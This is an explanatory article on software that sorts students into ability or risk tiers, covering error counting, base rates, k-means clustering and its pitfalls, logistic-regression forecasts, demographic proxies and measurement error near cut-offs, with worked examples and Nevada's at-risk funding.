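# Sorting students into ability tiers by algorithm: accuracy, labelling harm and fairness

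## What ability-tier software is and how its errors are counted

Ability-tier software uses the data a school or college holds about its students to sort them into a few ordered groups, such as excellent, good and weak, or low, moderate and high risk. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two fictional students, composed from fieldwork at a public college in Ontario. The first is nineteen and in her first weeks at college. She is managing well, but the software has put her in its highest-risk tier, largely because of her postal code, her source of funding and her being the first in her family to go to college. This places her on an adviser's list of forty students, and over the next month the adviser will call her in, draft a support plan and perhaps send her to tutoring. The second student, newly arrived from abroad, is struggling with coursework in his third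 language. The software scores him as a likely success because past international students completed their studies at high rates. Nobody calls him, and he does not register for the winter term.

Her placement is a flag, which is a placement in the lowest tier or the highest-risk tier that is meant to prompt help. It is also a false alarm, because she would have succeeded anyway. The international student is a missed student, because the software did not flag him and he dropped out.

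An adviser's call is one of several things that can depend on a student's tier. In a reading program, the tier may set the difficulty of the next passage, and in a primary classroom it may determine which maths group a child joins. In Nevada, it determines how much money a school district receives. Sometimes the tier has no effect because nobody acts on the list.

### What a tier is, and what it is not

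Ability-tier software assigns each student, as a whole, to one of a few ordered groups called tiers. Most systems calculate a score for each student, often with a classifier trained on data from past students, and then divide the range of scores into bands. The score that separates one tier from the next is the cut-off. Other systems group similar students directly, with methods such as k-means.

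Some systems use fixed rules instead of machine learning. The Hechinger Report's *Tracking student data falls short in combating absenteeism at school* describes a large American district that colour-coded its students by absence. Green meant "on track", yellow meant "at risk" and applied to students who had missed more than 4% of the school year, and red meant "off track" and applied from 10%, or 18 days. In 2020–21, one student in six had missed that many days.

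A more elaborate algorithm from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software keeps school records, gives each student a "grad score" between 50 and 150, which can change daily (Education Week, 2024). A low score means a poor chance of graduating on time. The score draws on about 70 data points, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Nevada uses it. These include grade average, lateness, absences, immigrant status and changes of home address (Great Basin Sun, *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*).

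The red tier has a fixed threshold of ten per cent of the school year, so it would be empty if every student attended well. Nevada's at-risk tier is instead the lowest fifth of scores in the state, which The Nevada Independent gave as a score of 72 or less. That tier stays about the same size however well students are doing, and a student can leave it because other students' scores fell. Nevada Department of Education's *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records that 47% of the students eligible for at-risk money in 2022–23 were no longer eligible a year later, though the total number eligible fell by only 3.6%. Changes in the score accounted for 27 of those 47 percentage points, and most of the other students who lost eligibility had left the state's school system.

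A tier sums up a student and usually includes a forecast, whereas a mark records work the student has already done. The two overlap only partly. Tanner and colleagues found that 60% of Nevada's at-risk students scored at the lowest level of the state English test, but so did 26% of the students outside that tier.

An estimate of mastery is much narrower than a tier. An adaptive program may put a child's chance of subtracting fractions correctly at 80% and revise that figure after her next answer, but the figure does not measure how well she reads. A qualified person diagnoses a condition, such as dyslexia, after examining the child, whereas a dyslexia screener only identifies children who should be examined. A school track is a standing arrangement of classes or courses. Software can help decide who enters a track, but a student's tier can also change overnight without changing her timetable.

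American schools also use "tier" for levels of support, which adds to the confusion. The Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* includes a scheme in which Tier 1 covers at least 80% of students, Tier 2 covers 10–15% and Tier 3 covers 3–5%. Those tiers describe how much help a student gets, whereas a software tier is a judgement about the student that may not lead to any help.

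### The products and how widely schools use them

Four kinds of product do most of this sorting. Adaptive learning programs adjust the work to a student's answers. Screeners are short reading or maths tests given to a whole year group to pick out children who may need more attention. School early warning systems predict who will fail or drop out, mostly from attendance, behaviour and course grades. College advising platforms predict the same outcomes for undergraduates.

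One product can belong to more than one kind. Amira listens to children read aloud and detects their mistakes; it tutors them, tests their reading and screens them for dyslexia. New Mexico and Idaho require it for assessments and six more states authorise it, according to *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026). New Mexico has required it from kindergarten to second grade since the 2025–26 school year, although two districts there paused it in the summer of 2026 over privacy. Nevada's state board chose another program, i-Ready, as the statewide early reading assessment in November 2025, according to *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (Nevada State Board of Education, 2025). i-Ready replaced a test called MAP Growth, which districts may still ask to use.

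The best recent figure on early warning comes from a June 2025 survey by the US National Center for Education Statistics. In it, 62% of public schools said they used a "universal screening tool" that identifies at-risk students from student-level data (Education Research Report, *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results*, 2025). The share of schools with a predictive model is probably lower, because a school with a colour-coded attendance sheet could also answer yes. Sparks (2024), in *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost*, wrote that a large majority of US districts had adopted early warning systems, most recently to fight chronic absence. Wisconsin has run one for the whole state. Private schools in the United Arab Emirates have also adopted AI "smart alert" programs to spot students who are falling behind and plan help for them (Bayoumi, *«إنذار ذكي» لرصد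 تعثر الطلبة الأكاديمي في مدارس خاصة*, 2026).

Predicting student success is one of the most common uses of AI in colleges, according to *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025). The inputs can include demographic data, earlier results, financial need and swipes of a student's ID card. Many colleges buy the predictions from platforms such as EAB Navigate360 or Civitas Learning. Others use tools such as DataRobot, which choose the algorithm automatically. McConvey and colleagues point out that the vendors' contracts generally forbid a college to inspect or change the model, so the college can only use the scores and choose the cut-off.

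### What the same error costs in different uses

When a tier leads only to an offer of help, a false alarm takes an hour of the adviser's time, and the student can decline. But McConvey and colleagues worry that the student may take the flag as the college's verdict that she does not belong. If the adviser has time to spare, little more than that hour is lost, but if the list's forty places are full, each false alarm keeps off another student, who may be the one who drops out.

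Errors in choosing the level of teaching work differently. A capable student placed in the bottom tier gets easier work and may never see the harder material that would let her show the placement was wrong. A student who needed the bottom tier but was missed sits through lessons he cannot follow. Gándara and Anahideh warn that models that recommend courses or majors could steer students of colour away from advanced classes if the predictions underrate them.

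Errors are hardest to correct when predictions are used to ration places or money, because someone else has already received them. In admissions, a wrong prediction of failure can keep out an applicant who would have graduated, and the college never finds out because she never enrols.

Nevada gives districts extra money for students placed in the low tier. It was the first state to put a machine-learning indicator of student need into its funding formula. Tanner and colleagues give the extra amount for fiscal year 2025 as about $3,294 per at-risk student, which is the base of $9,414 multiplied by 0.35. A district therefore receives extra money for a student who is flagged by mistake and would have graduated anyway, but nothing extra for an at-risk student the indicator misses.

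After switching to the score, Nevada spent more money on far fewer at-risk students. Under the earlier definition, the state counted 271,618 at-risk students and spent $66.9 million on them, or about $246 each, according to the Nevada Department of Education. In 2023–24, under the score, it spent $197.8 million on 63,049 students, or about $3,138 each. In 2024–25 the tier included 94,673 students, but schools received no at-risk money for about 34,000 of them because they already received special education or English learner funds for those students.

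Tanner and colleagues' case for rationing this way is that an indicator tied to a particular outcome targets money at that outcome better than a broad category such as family poverty, which treats every member as equally needy. They add that the algorithm must be accurate. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now disagrees in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*. It objects to the fixed fifth, and to the fact that a student who improves with extra help can lose the money that paid for it. It also relays a school principal's account of a homeless student who did not qualify after staff had worked hard to keep the student on track.

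That student may not be a missed student in the strict sense, since he or she may well graduate. The principal was talking about need, but the score predicts graduation. Better accuracy would not settle that disagreement, because even a perfect forecast would leave out students who graduate only because of their teachers' unpaid efforts. In April 2026 the state's working group on the at-risk formula was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved before recommending changes, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes* (2026).

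### Counting the errors

Suppose a college has 1,000 new students, 100 of whom will fail. The software flags 160 students, and 70 of them fail.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 (false alarms) | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 (missed students) | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software placed 880 of the 1,000 students correctly (70 it flagged and 810 it did not), so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 88% of its placements are right. But software that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of students and would help none of them. Precision, the share of flagged students who do have the predicted outcome, is 70 out of 160, or 44%. An adviser who meets every flagged student would therefore spend more than half of her meetings with students who would have passed.

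Both oddities come from the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, which here is 10%. Successful students outnumber failing ones by nine to one, so even a small rate of error among them produces many false alarms. In the table the software flags 70% of the students who will fail and 10% of those who will succeed. Write *c* for the first share, *f* for the second and *b* for the base rate, and

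precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

At a college where 300 students in 1,000 will fail, the same software, with the same *c* and *f*, flags 280 students, of whom 210 fail, so precision rises to 75%. Where only 20 in 1,000 will fail, it flags 112, of whom 14 fail, and precision is 12.5%. Readers can therefore infer little about one institution from a precision figure at another unless they know both base rates.

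A cut-off based on rank adds errors of its own, even when the algorithm ranks students perfectly. If the rule is to flag the lowest fifth, the software must flag 200 of every 1,000 students. It will raise at least 100 false alarms if only 100 students are going to fail, and miss at least 100 failing students if 300 are. A list limited to forty students has the same problem, and in the college in the table it would leave out at least 60 of the 100 students who fail.

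A lower cut-off for flagging students catches more of those who will fail but also flags more who will not. One way to choose the cut-off is to pick the one with the highest Youden's *J*, which is the share of failing students flagged minus the share of successful students flagged. In the table, *J* is 70% minus 10%, or 0.6. *The Chronic(les) of Absenteeism Measurement* (2026) applies this method to the absences of 8,891 Boston students, followed from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade, with test scores as the outcome, and argues for a lower threshold of chronic absence. However, *J* gives the two shares equal weight. A college that considers a missed student far worse than a wasted appointment should flag more students than this method would, and an admissions office that is most concerned about turning away good applicants should predict failure less often.

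The risk scores behind the tiers are calibrated if about 30% of students given a 30% risk have the outcome, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a useful but weak property. Software that gave all 1,000 students in the table a risk of 10% would be calibrated for the group as a whole but could not tell any of them apart. Calibration also does not prevent false alarms. If a college flags everyone with a calibrated risk of 30% or more, about seven in ten of the students at the 30% threshold will succeed. The tier hides this because the dashboard shows both a student at 30% and a student at 90% as "high risk".

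Published error rates need careful reading because researchers define the "positive" outcome differently. McConvey and colleagues define it as finishing the programme, so their "false positive" is a struggling student whom no adviser sees. Gándara and Anahideh also count graduation as positive and call a wrong prediction of failure a "false negative". In a study that treats dropping out as positive, the meanings of the two terms are swapped.

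The table is also reliable only if nobody acted on the flags. If an adviser calls a flagged student who would have failed, and the student passes because of the call, the records will show the flag as a false alarm.

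## How clustering and classification turn profile data into tiers

Software assigns students to tiers using fixed rules, clustering or classification. Clustering needs only the features of current students, whereas a classifier also needs the outcomes of past students. The usual clustering method is k-means, which Schubert (2022) describes in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* as the most used and most taught.

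### K-means on a class of six

An analyst sorting six students with marks of 48, 52, 55, 70, 74 and 90 first chooses *k*, the number of groups, which is three here. The program then places three centres, often on students it picks at random, such as those with marks of 52, 55 and 90. It assigns each student to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats both steps until no student changes group.

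| Round | Centres | Groups | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52, 55, 90 | {48, 52}, {55, 70}, {74, 90} | 248.5 |
| 2 | 50, 62.5, 82 | {48, 52, 55}, {70}, {74, 90} | 152.7 |
| 3 | 51.7, 70, 82 | {48, 52, 55}, {70, 74}, {90} | 32.7 |

In a fourth round the centres move to 51.7, 72 and 90, no student changes group, and the program stops.

The last column is the quantity that k-means tries to make as small as possible. Write *x*ᵢ for the features of student *i* and *m*ⱼ for centre *j*, and

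SSE = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ‖².

The program squares each student's distance to the nearest centre and adds up the results. The table gives this sum after each centre has moved to the mean of its new group. With one feature, the distance is the gap between two marks. With several, the program squares the gap on each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. Squaring the distances gives large ones more weight, which is why the student with 90 ends up alone. Grouping her with the students who scored 70 and 74 would add 216 to the sum.

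The analyst can now call the top group "excellent", the middle group "good" and the bottom group "weak", so the student with 74 is "good". In another class with marks of 74, 76, 85, 87, 96 and 98, the groups with *k* = 3 would be {74, 76}, {85, 87} and {96, 98}, and the same 74 would be "weak". The tier describes her position in a class, which depends on her classmates' marks, so a teacher who takes it as a statement about her ability is misreading it.

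### Choices that move students between tiers

A student's tier depends on the number of groups, *k*, as well as on classmates' scores. With *k* = 2, the best division of the first class is {48, 52, 55} and {70, 74, 90}, which puts the student with 74 in the top tier. With *k* = 4, the student with 48 is alone at the bottom, and those with 52 and 55 move up a tier with the same marks.

The starting centres can also change the result, because k-means stops when its two steps can no longer improve the grouping, even if a better one exists. *Application of k-Means Clustering algorithm for prediction of Students' Academic Performance* (Oyelade, Oladipupo and Obagbuwa, 2010) lists two ways to start: a random sample of students, or the first *k* in the file. If the file lists the six marks in ascending order, the second way starts from 48, 52 and 55 and ends with {48}, {52, 55} and {70, 74, 90}.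 The sum of squared errors is 228.5, about seven times the best value, and 74 is now labelled "excellent". The teacher would get no warning, because the program has run correctly and returned three groups.

The usual remedy is to run the program many times and keep the result with the smallest sum. In *Learning Behavioral Characteristics and Teaching Intervention Strategies of Midwifery Students*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it 20 times with k-means++, a variant that spreads the first centres apart.

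More restarts do not help if the features have very different scales. Suppose a college clusters students on their grade average, from 0 to 4, and their number of logins, from 0 to 300. Ana has an average of 3.8 and 40 logins, Ben 1.2 and 50, and Chloe 3.7 and 120. Ana's grades are close to Chloe's and far better than Ben's, but in k-means she is about 10 units from Ben and 80 from Chloe, because the distances depend almost entirely on logins.

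Analysts therefore usually standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely students vary. If the standard deviations are 0.8 for grades and 60 for logins, Ana is now 3.3 units from Ben and 1.3 from Chloe. Sun and colleagues standardised their features and say this made the grouping objective, "without subjective feature weighting". But giving every feature equal weight is also a subjective choice, because it treats a forum post as mattering as much as an exam.

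Standardising can also give a rare yes-or-no feature a surprisingly large weight. If one student in ten has some characteristic, its standard deviation is 0.3, so two students who differ only in that characteristic are 3.3 units apart, as far apart as Ana and Ben.

When two features measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice. In *Longitudinal Learner Participation Profiling in Online Learning*, Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026) began with eight measures of activity in Moodle, a common online course platform. Two of them, the rate of switching between active and inactive weeks and the rate of returning after inactivity, had a correlation of about 0.97. They kept five of the eight measures.

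### Checking the number of groups

Analysts mostly use two checks to choose *k*, the number of groups. The elbow method plots the sum of squared errors against *k* and looks for the bend after which extra groups reduce the sum only slightly. For the six marks, the smallest sums for one to six groups are 1,289, 249, 33, 12.5, 4.5 and 0. The sum falls with every added group, and a reader could reasonably place the bend at two or three groups.

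The silhouette compares a student's average distance to the rest of her own group, *a*, with her average distance to the nearest other group, *b*:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

A silhouette value *s* near 1 means that a student sits well inside her group, and a value near 0 means that she is on the border between two groups. With three groups, the student with 74 is 4 marks from the only other student in her group and 16 from the student with 90, so her *s* is 0.75. If a student alone in a group counts as 0, by convention, the class average is 0.64 with three groups. It is slightly higher, 0.65, with two groups, which place the student with 74 in the top group.

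Neither the silhouette nor the elbow plot shows that real groups exist. Schubert tried both on artificial data that contained none. The silhouette indicated four groups in points scattered evenly over an area and three in a single bell-shaped cloud, and the elbow plots looked much like those for data with true groups. School marks often form one continuous spread, so an analyst may find that three tiers "fit best" even when a class has no natural divisions. The silhouette also can't indicate a single group, because its formula needs a second group for comparison.

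Schubert recommends other checks, though these can also fail. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra groups, gave the correct answer, one group, for both artificial data sets. The gap statistic, which compares the data with random data, was also correct for the bell-shaped cloud but gave 14 or more groups for the evenly scattered points.

A significance test on the finished groups does not settle the matter either. Sun and colleagues tested whether their three groups of midwifery students differed, obtained p-values below 0.01 for every pair, and took this as support for the grouping. Schubert rules out such tests because the algorithm has already chosen the groups to make their means differ. Cutting a continuous range of marks into thirds, for example, also produces groups with different averages.

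K-means can still help a teacher who has three tables and wants the children at each to be working at a similar level. The groups don't have to reflect real divisions among the children to be useful in this way, but problems start when someone names them.

### People add the names

K-means returns numbered groups, and a person decides what to call them. Oyelade and colleagues ran k-means with three, four and five groups on one semester's results for 79 students in nine courses at a private Nigerian university. They named each group by looking up its average mark in a table where 70 and above was "Excellent", 60–69 "Very Good", 50–59 "Good" and so on down to "Poor".

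With *k* = 3, the group averages were 62.22 ("Very Good"), 53.03 ("Good") and 45.73 ("Very Fair"). The reported group sizes of 25, 29 and 15 add up to 69, which leaves out ten of the 79 students. With *k* = 5, all 79 appear, but two groups are named "Very Good" and two "Good", so the five groups have only three names. The researchers labelled a group of nine with an average of 43.65 "Fair", but it also fits "Poor", because the table gives "Fair" for 40–45 and "Poor" for anything below 45.

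Oyelade and colleagues argued that sorting students by average mark gives too narrow a view of their work, yet they named each group by its average mark alone. This is also less exact than labelling each student by their own average, since a student who averaged 71 would be "Excellent" individually but "Very Good" as a member of the group that averages 62.

Other researchers name the tiers before they run the clustering. Aulia, Wibowo and colleagues (2026), in *Analisis Clustering Data Mahasiswa Berdasarkan Nilai Akademik Menggunakan K-Means*, clustered 50 informatics students in Indonesia by their marks in four courses. They set *k* at three, for high, medium and low performance, and got groups of 17, 21 and 12. The "low" group's average mark in each course was between 65.8 and 69.5, which would be "Very Good" in the Nigerian table, and no student in the class scored below 60 in any course.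 The researchers suggest that the study programme give the low group more attention or a better-suited teaching strategy. This may help those students, but the clustering would have produced a bottom group however well the class had done.

Naming the groups takes more interpretation when the features are behavioural. Sun and colleagues clustered 120 students on twelve features, including video completion, quiz marks, logins and scores for a simulated delivery. They chose *k* = 3, where the elbow plot bent, although their stated rule also required the highest silhouette score and three groups gave only the second highest. They named the groups "balanced and active", "theory weak" and "practice lagging", based on the features on which each group's average stood out.

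On six of the twelve features, those averages are above zero for all three groups. Standardising sets the class average to zero, and the three groups that make up the class cannot all be above it. Either the numbers are wrong or the researchers standardised against a different set of students. This matters because the groups' names depend on these averages.

The name given to a cluster is sometimes a guess about students' motives. Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues (2026), in *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?*, clustered first-year computing students at the University of Zambia by their days of Moodle activity and their exam marks. One small group was very active and tended to fail. The researchers suggest "obsessive but unproductive engagement", such as checking grades repeatedly. Those students may equally have been working hard and struggling, and a count of active days cannot distinguish between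 these explanations.

### Do the groups describe lasting types of student?

A name like "practice lagging" suggests a lasting trait. *Student Competency Assessment and Presentation Methods Based on Algorithm Courses* (2026), a k-means study of programming students, explicitly treats learning dispositions as fairly stable over time and argues that a teacher who knows a student's cognitive style can to some extent predict later performance. Two larger studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt this.

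Lyu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, used logs from a tutoring program for the TOEIC English test. They described about 5,000 active learners by nine features of how they studied, such as how often they watched videos, revised answers or read explanations. The silhouette score was highest with five groups. Four were distinct (reading-focused, video-heavy, revision-heavy and problem-first), but the fifth held 65% of the learners, who were close to average on every feature. Defining the features differently changed the best number of groups from five to two. An algorithm that looks for dense clumps of learners found none and marked every learner as noise.

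The five groups nevertheless changed little when the researchers repeated the clustering on random samples of 80% of the learners. Agreement with the original groups was 0.98 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But when they clustered the same people using only the first half of each log, agreement with the full-log groups was 0.25. A method can group the same data consistently without having found lasting differences between learners.

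Lyu and colleagues then tested how well the first-half groups predicted second-half outcomes. Group membership accounted for 10.6% of the variation in whether learners kept practising, 2.1% in whether they finished their items, and 0.3% in correct answers given without help. The last figure could be due to chance. The weak link with mastery is not surprising, because the features deliberately left out correctness, but many tiers rest on this kind of behavioural data. The study covered only people with at least 50 answers in one program, and it measured mastery within that program, not in an outside exam. Within those limits, the groups could help a school find learners who are likely to stop practising, but would be a poor guide to who knows the material.

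The South African study by Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl found a different flaw. It covers 16,448 records, each for one student in one course, from 4,599 students in 152 courses of different lengths. The groups at first partly reflected course length, with group membership accounting for 38% of the variation in the number of weeks observed. The researchers had already divided activity by the number of weeks, but this did not remove the effect, because one active week is a quarter of a four-week course but a twelfth of a twelve-week one. They then subtracted the value expected for a course of that length, and the 38% fell to 3%.

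Even so, their checks gave different answers for the number of groups. Some pointed to two and others to four, and one family of models kept improving up to six. The researchers kept both the two broad groups and a finer set of four, which they named "gradually declining", "early-concentrated", "cyclical variable" and "sustained active". They also counted how many of eight separate clusterings agreed on each record's group, a check most clustering studies omit. For 8% of records, fewer than half of the clusterings agreed. The share was 26% in "sustained active", the group with the most reassuring name.

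Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl conclude that schools should not act automatically on weakly supported placements and that the groups describe participation in a particular course, not a type of learner. They also excluded 45% of the eligible records from the clustering because those students were active in at most one week, though these may be the students a college worries about most.

Clustering methods that do not require *k* in advance still leave the analyst with choices that affect the number of groups. Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, grouped 1,343 engineering students in Argentina, 57% of whom dropped out. One method gave about 50 small groups, too many to plan support around. Another gave 13, with names such as "early structural crisis" and "hidden vulnerability", and Paz kept those because they were easier to interpret and use. Usefulness to staff is a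 sensible reason to prefer 13 groups, but it does not show that the students naturally divide that way.

### Classification: learning from past outcomes

A classifier needs an outcome to predict. Phiri and colleagues defined it as a final exam mark below 45% in a first-year course on computer systems. Of 284 past students in four year groups, 98 had failed by that definition. For each student the researchers also had information from early in the course, including a weighted average of three quizzes (*Q*) and the first test (*T*):

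*M* = 0.10*Q*₁ + 0.15*Q*₂ + 0.20*Q*₃ + 0.55*T*₁.

A student who scores 40, 50 and 60 in the quizzes and 30 in the test has an *M* of 40. The researchers set these weights with the course instructor, rather than having the computer learn them, because they considered the later and broader assessments more informative.

Their best model was a logistic regression, which combines the features into a score *z* and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

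*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here each *x* is a feature and each *w* is a weight. During training, the computer searches for the weights that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. The researchers set aside the records of 30% of the students for testing, and the model classified 75% of these students correctly.

All the features must date from before the prediction. If a "first-month" warning uses a grade from the second term, the model will perform very well on old records but fail on new students, who do not have that grade yet. Paz calls this leakage and designs the whole data set to prevent it.

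Students with risks of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 would all be flagged at a cut-off of 0.4, two of them at 0.5 and only one at 0.65. Phiri and colleagues compared these three cut-offs and estimated that raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.65 would reduce the share of failing students caught from 92% to 81% and increase precision from 50% to 70%. A college cannot determine from the data which cut-off to use. Phiri and colleagues recommend 0.5 in one part of the paper and describe using the model at 0.65 in another.

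A cut-off of 0.5 may not mean an even chance of failing. Because fewer students fail than pass, Phiri and colleagues trained the model on a rebalanced set, to which software had added artificial failing students similar to the real ones. If failures make up half of the training set but only 34.5% of real outcomes, an otherwise well-calibrated model will give a risk of 0.5 to students whose true risk is about 35%. The model can still rank students correctly, but an adviser should not read its score as a percentage chance of failing.

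A trained classifier with a fixed cut-off treats the student who scored 74 the same in both of the classes above, because her classmates' marks are not among its features. It compares her with past students, who may have studied under different conditions. In the Zambian course, the average mark in the first test was 52.5 in 2017/18 and 13.3 in 2019/20, the year the pandemic struck, so a 40 was below average in the first year and far above it in the second. The researchers added a feature for the pandemic years, but a college that trains a model on old records cannot add one for a disruption that has not happened yet.

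### How demographic features enter, directly or through a stand-in

The analyst codes a demographic feature as a column of ones and zeros, and the model gives that column a weight, as it does every other column. Suppose "pays own fees" has a weight of 0.5 in a logistic regression. A student whose other features give her a 30% risk has a 41% risk if she pays her own fees, so a 40% cut-off flags her only because she pays them. The model adds the same 0.5 to *z* for every student who pays her own fees, whether or not money is a problem for her.

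*A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (2023) examined 62 papers and found that 28 used demographic data as an input. In 27, the inputs included at least one protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability. Phiri and colleagues used gender and sponsorship, with sponsorship as a proxy for money. They found that paying one's own fees raised the predicted risk, while gender had little influence. In Paz's study, age at entry was among the strongest predictors.

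Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023) report in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that, among commercial products for American schools, PowerSchool uses demographic features to predict risk, whereas Infinite Campus and BrightBytes do not. The distinction is not clear-cut, because Infinite Campus's grad score uses immigrant status and changes of home address. Baker and colleagues count moving between homes or schools as a demographic variable, though a less common one.

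The case for including such features is that disadvantage can affect students in ways their marks and attendance do not show. If two students with the same record face different obstacles, a model without demographic features will give them the same risk and be wrong about at least one. Some researchers add that leaving race out amounts to pretending it has no effect. Researchers still disagree about how removing it changes predictions. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) examined this by building dropout models with and without protected attributes.

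Baker and colleagues oppose using demographic features as predictors, though they want schools to use the same data to check a model for fairness. One reason is that a school can act on absence but usually cannot house a homeless student. A model that includes both features may give homelessness some of the weight it would otherwise give absence, making staff less likely to notice that attendance is a problem. The student's predicted risk may then stay high even after the school gets her back into class.

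Baker and colleagues' other reason is that a model can learn bias from its training data. They describe a model of course grades that became more accurate when its developers added students' race. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group had received lower final grades. They read this as the model picking up bias in the instructors' grading. Despite the gain in accuracy, telling those instructors that the students were "at risk" would have done little to help the students.

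Deleting the column does not remove the information if other features carry it. Suppose 80% of a college's Black students and 10% of its other students live in one postcode. A weight on that postcode changes the scores of most of the Black students and few of the others, even though the model has no data on race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that harms people of a certain racial origin by refusing loans by postcode. It calls such overlaps "redundant encodings", a term from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst. The software that flagged the Ontario student also relied largely on her postal code. Paz's features include a deprivation index linked to postcode, parents' education and distance from campus, any of which could carry information about a student's class or ethnic background.

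Activity logs can also reflect whether a student has a computer. In a survey of 29 current and past students of the Zambian course, more than three-quarters said that lacking a computer affected their results. Phiri and colleagues tried computer ownership as a feature but left it out of the final model because the survey answers did not improve the predictions. The final model does include whether a student has any Moodle activity. A student without a computer or a reliable connection is more likely to have none, so this feature may partly measure what the survey question did. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl warn of a similar problem with their own logs, in which students who download the materials and study offline look inactive.

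Stripping out every stand-in also removes useful information, because many of them are relevant in their own right. A distant postcode can mean a two-hour bus journey to a nine o'clock class, and an adviser who knows that could move the student to an afternoon group. Barocas and Selbst's concern applies here because the same postcode can indicate both the long journey and the student's race, and a model cannot use one without the other.

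## How often students are put in the wrong tier

No single error rate applies to ability tiers, because people use them to mean different things. A teacher may read "weak" as a description of a student's current work, a forecast of their exam result or a judgement of their ability. Vendors and researchers use the word "accuracy" for all three, although each needs its own evidence.

### Present attainment, later outcomes and ability

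Researchers can check whether a tier matches a student's current attainment by comparing it with a separate, reliable test of the same material taken at about the same time. Garzón, Berger and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Prediction of Performance in Standardised Assessments from Computer-Based Formative Assessment Data*. They studied four Swiss cantons where pupils practise in a program called MINDSTEPS and also sit compulsory standardised tests. Ability estimates based on 38 million practice answers from about 112,000 pupils accounted for 30–48% of the variation in test results, less than pupils' earlier test results did. Many pupils would therefore be placed in different tiers depending on whether a school used the practice data or the test. Garzón and colleagues point out that effort varies more when pupils practise than when they sit the tests, since little depends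 on their practice answers.

To check a forecast, researchers have to know the later outcome, test the model on students whose records were not used to build it, and use only the features that staff had on the day of the forecast. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, applied these rules to 32,593 records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful student above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their best model reached 0.72 after one week of a course and 0.86 after eight weeks, with the largest gain in the third week. An adviser who acts in the first week has more time to help but will pick the wrong students more often than one who waits.

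Showing that a tier measures ability is harder. The tier would have to agree with several different tests of that ability and stay the same when only a student's circumstances changed. A forecast can be accurate without meeting either condition. In one of the leading models at the Open University, the total number of clicks was the most important feature in the first week, and average marks became the most important only later. Lê and colleagues note that some students click little and do well, because they study efficiently or already know the material, while others click a great deal and struggle.

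Features unrelated to ability can also improve a forecast. Besides students' age at entry, Paz accounts for inflation and long strikes in the year they entered. A strike may make a student more likely to drop out without making her less able.

The placement can also affect the outcome it seems to predict. Dutch primary teachers assign each pupil to a secondary school track and may raise the assignment if the pupil scores above a cut-off on an end-of-primary test. In *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*, De Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink (2023) studied pupils close to those cut-offs and found that 50–90% of them would be on the higher track after four years only if they started on it. A teacher who placed these pupils on the lower track and predicted that they would stay there would have been right, even though they could manage the higher one.

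### Measurement error near a cut-off

A student who takes two equivalent tests will usually get two slightly different scores. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between students, and the rest is chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance part in one student's score, is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

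A test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.90, which is good for a school test, has a standard error of 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points.

Suppose a student's true score, the average she would get over many equivalent tests, is 3 points above the cut-off. She scores below it whenever chance lowers her score by more than 3 points, or 0.63 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 26% of the time. The risk is 15% for a student 5 points above the cut-off and 2% for one who is 10 points above. A student whose true score is 3 points below the cut-off has the same 26% chance of scoring above it and missing out on help.

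A second test reduces the problem but does not remove it. The average of two equivalent tests has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the student 3 points above the cut-off still scores below it 19% of the time. A school could give the second test only to students close to a cut-off, if staff can see the scores as well as the tiers.

Every extra tier adds another cut-off, and a middle tier has one on each side. If a tier is 6 points wide, even a student whose true score is exactly in the middle is just 3 points from each cut-off, so her test score puts her in the wrong tier 53% of the time. The table gives the share of all students in the wrong tier for the same test, assuming an average score of 100 and that true scores and errors both follow a bell curve.

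| Number of tiers | Cut-offs | Students in the wrong tier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 92.5 and 107.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 85, 95, 105 and 115 | 31% |

Most of these students are only one tier away from the right one. However, the table covers only errors in measuring present attainment, and a forecast adds more errors.

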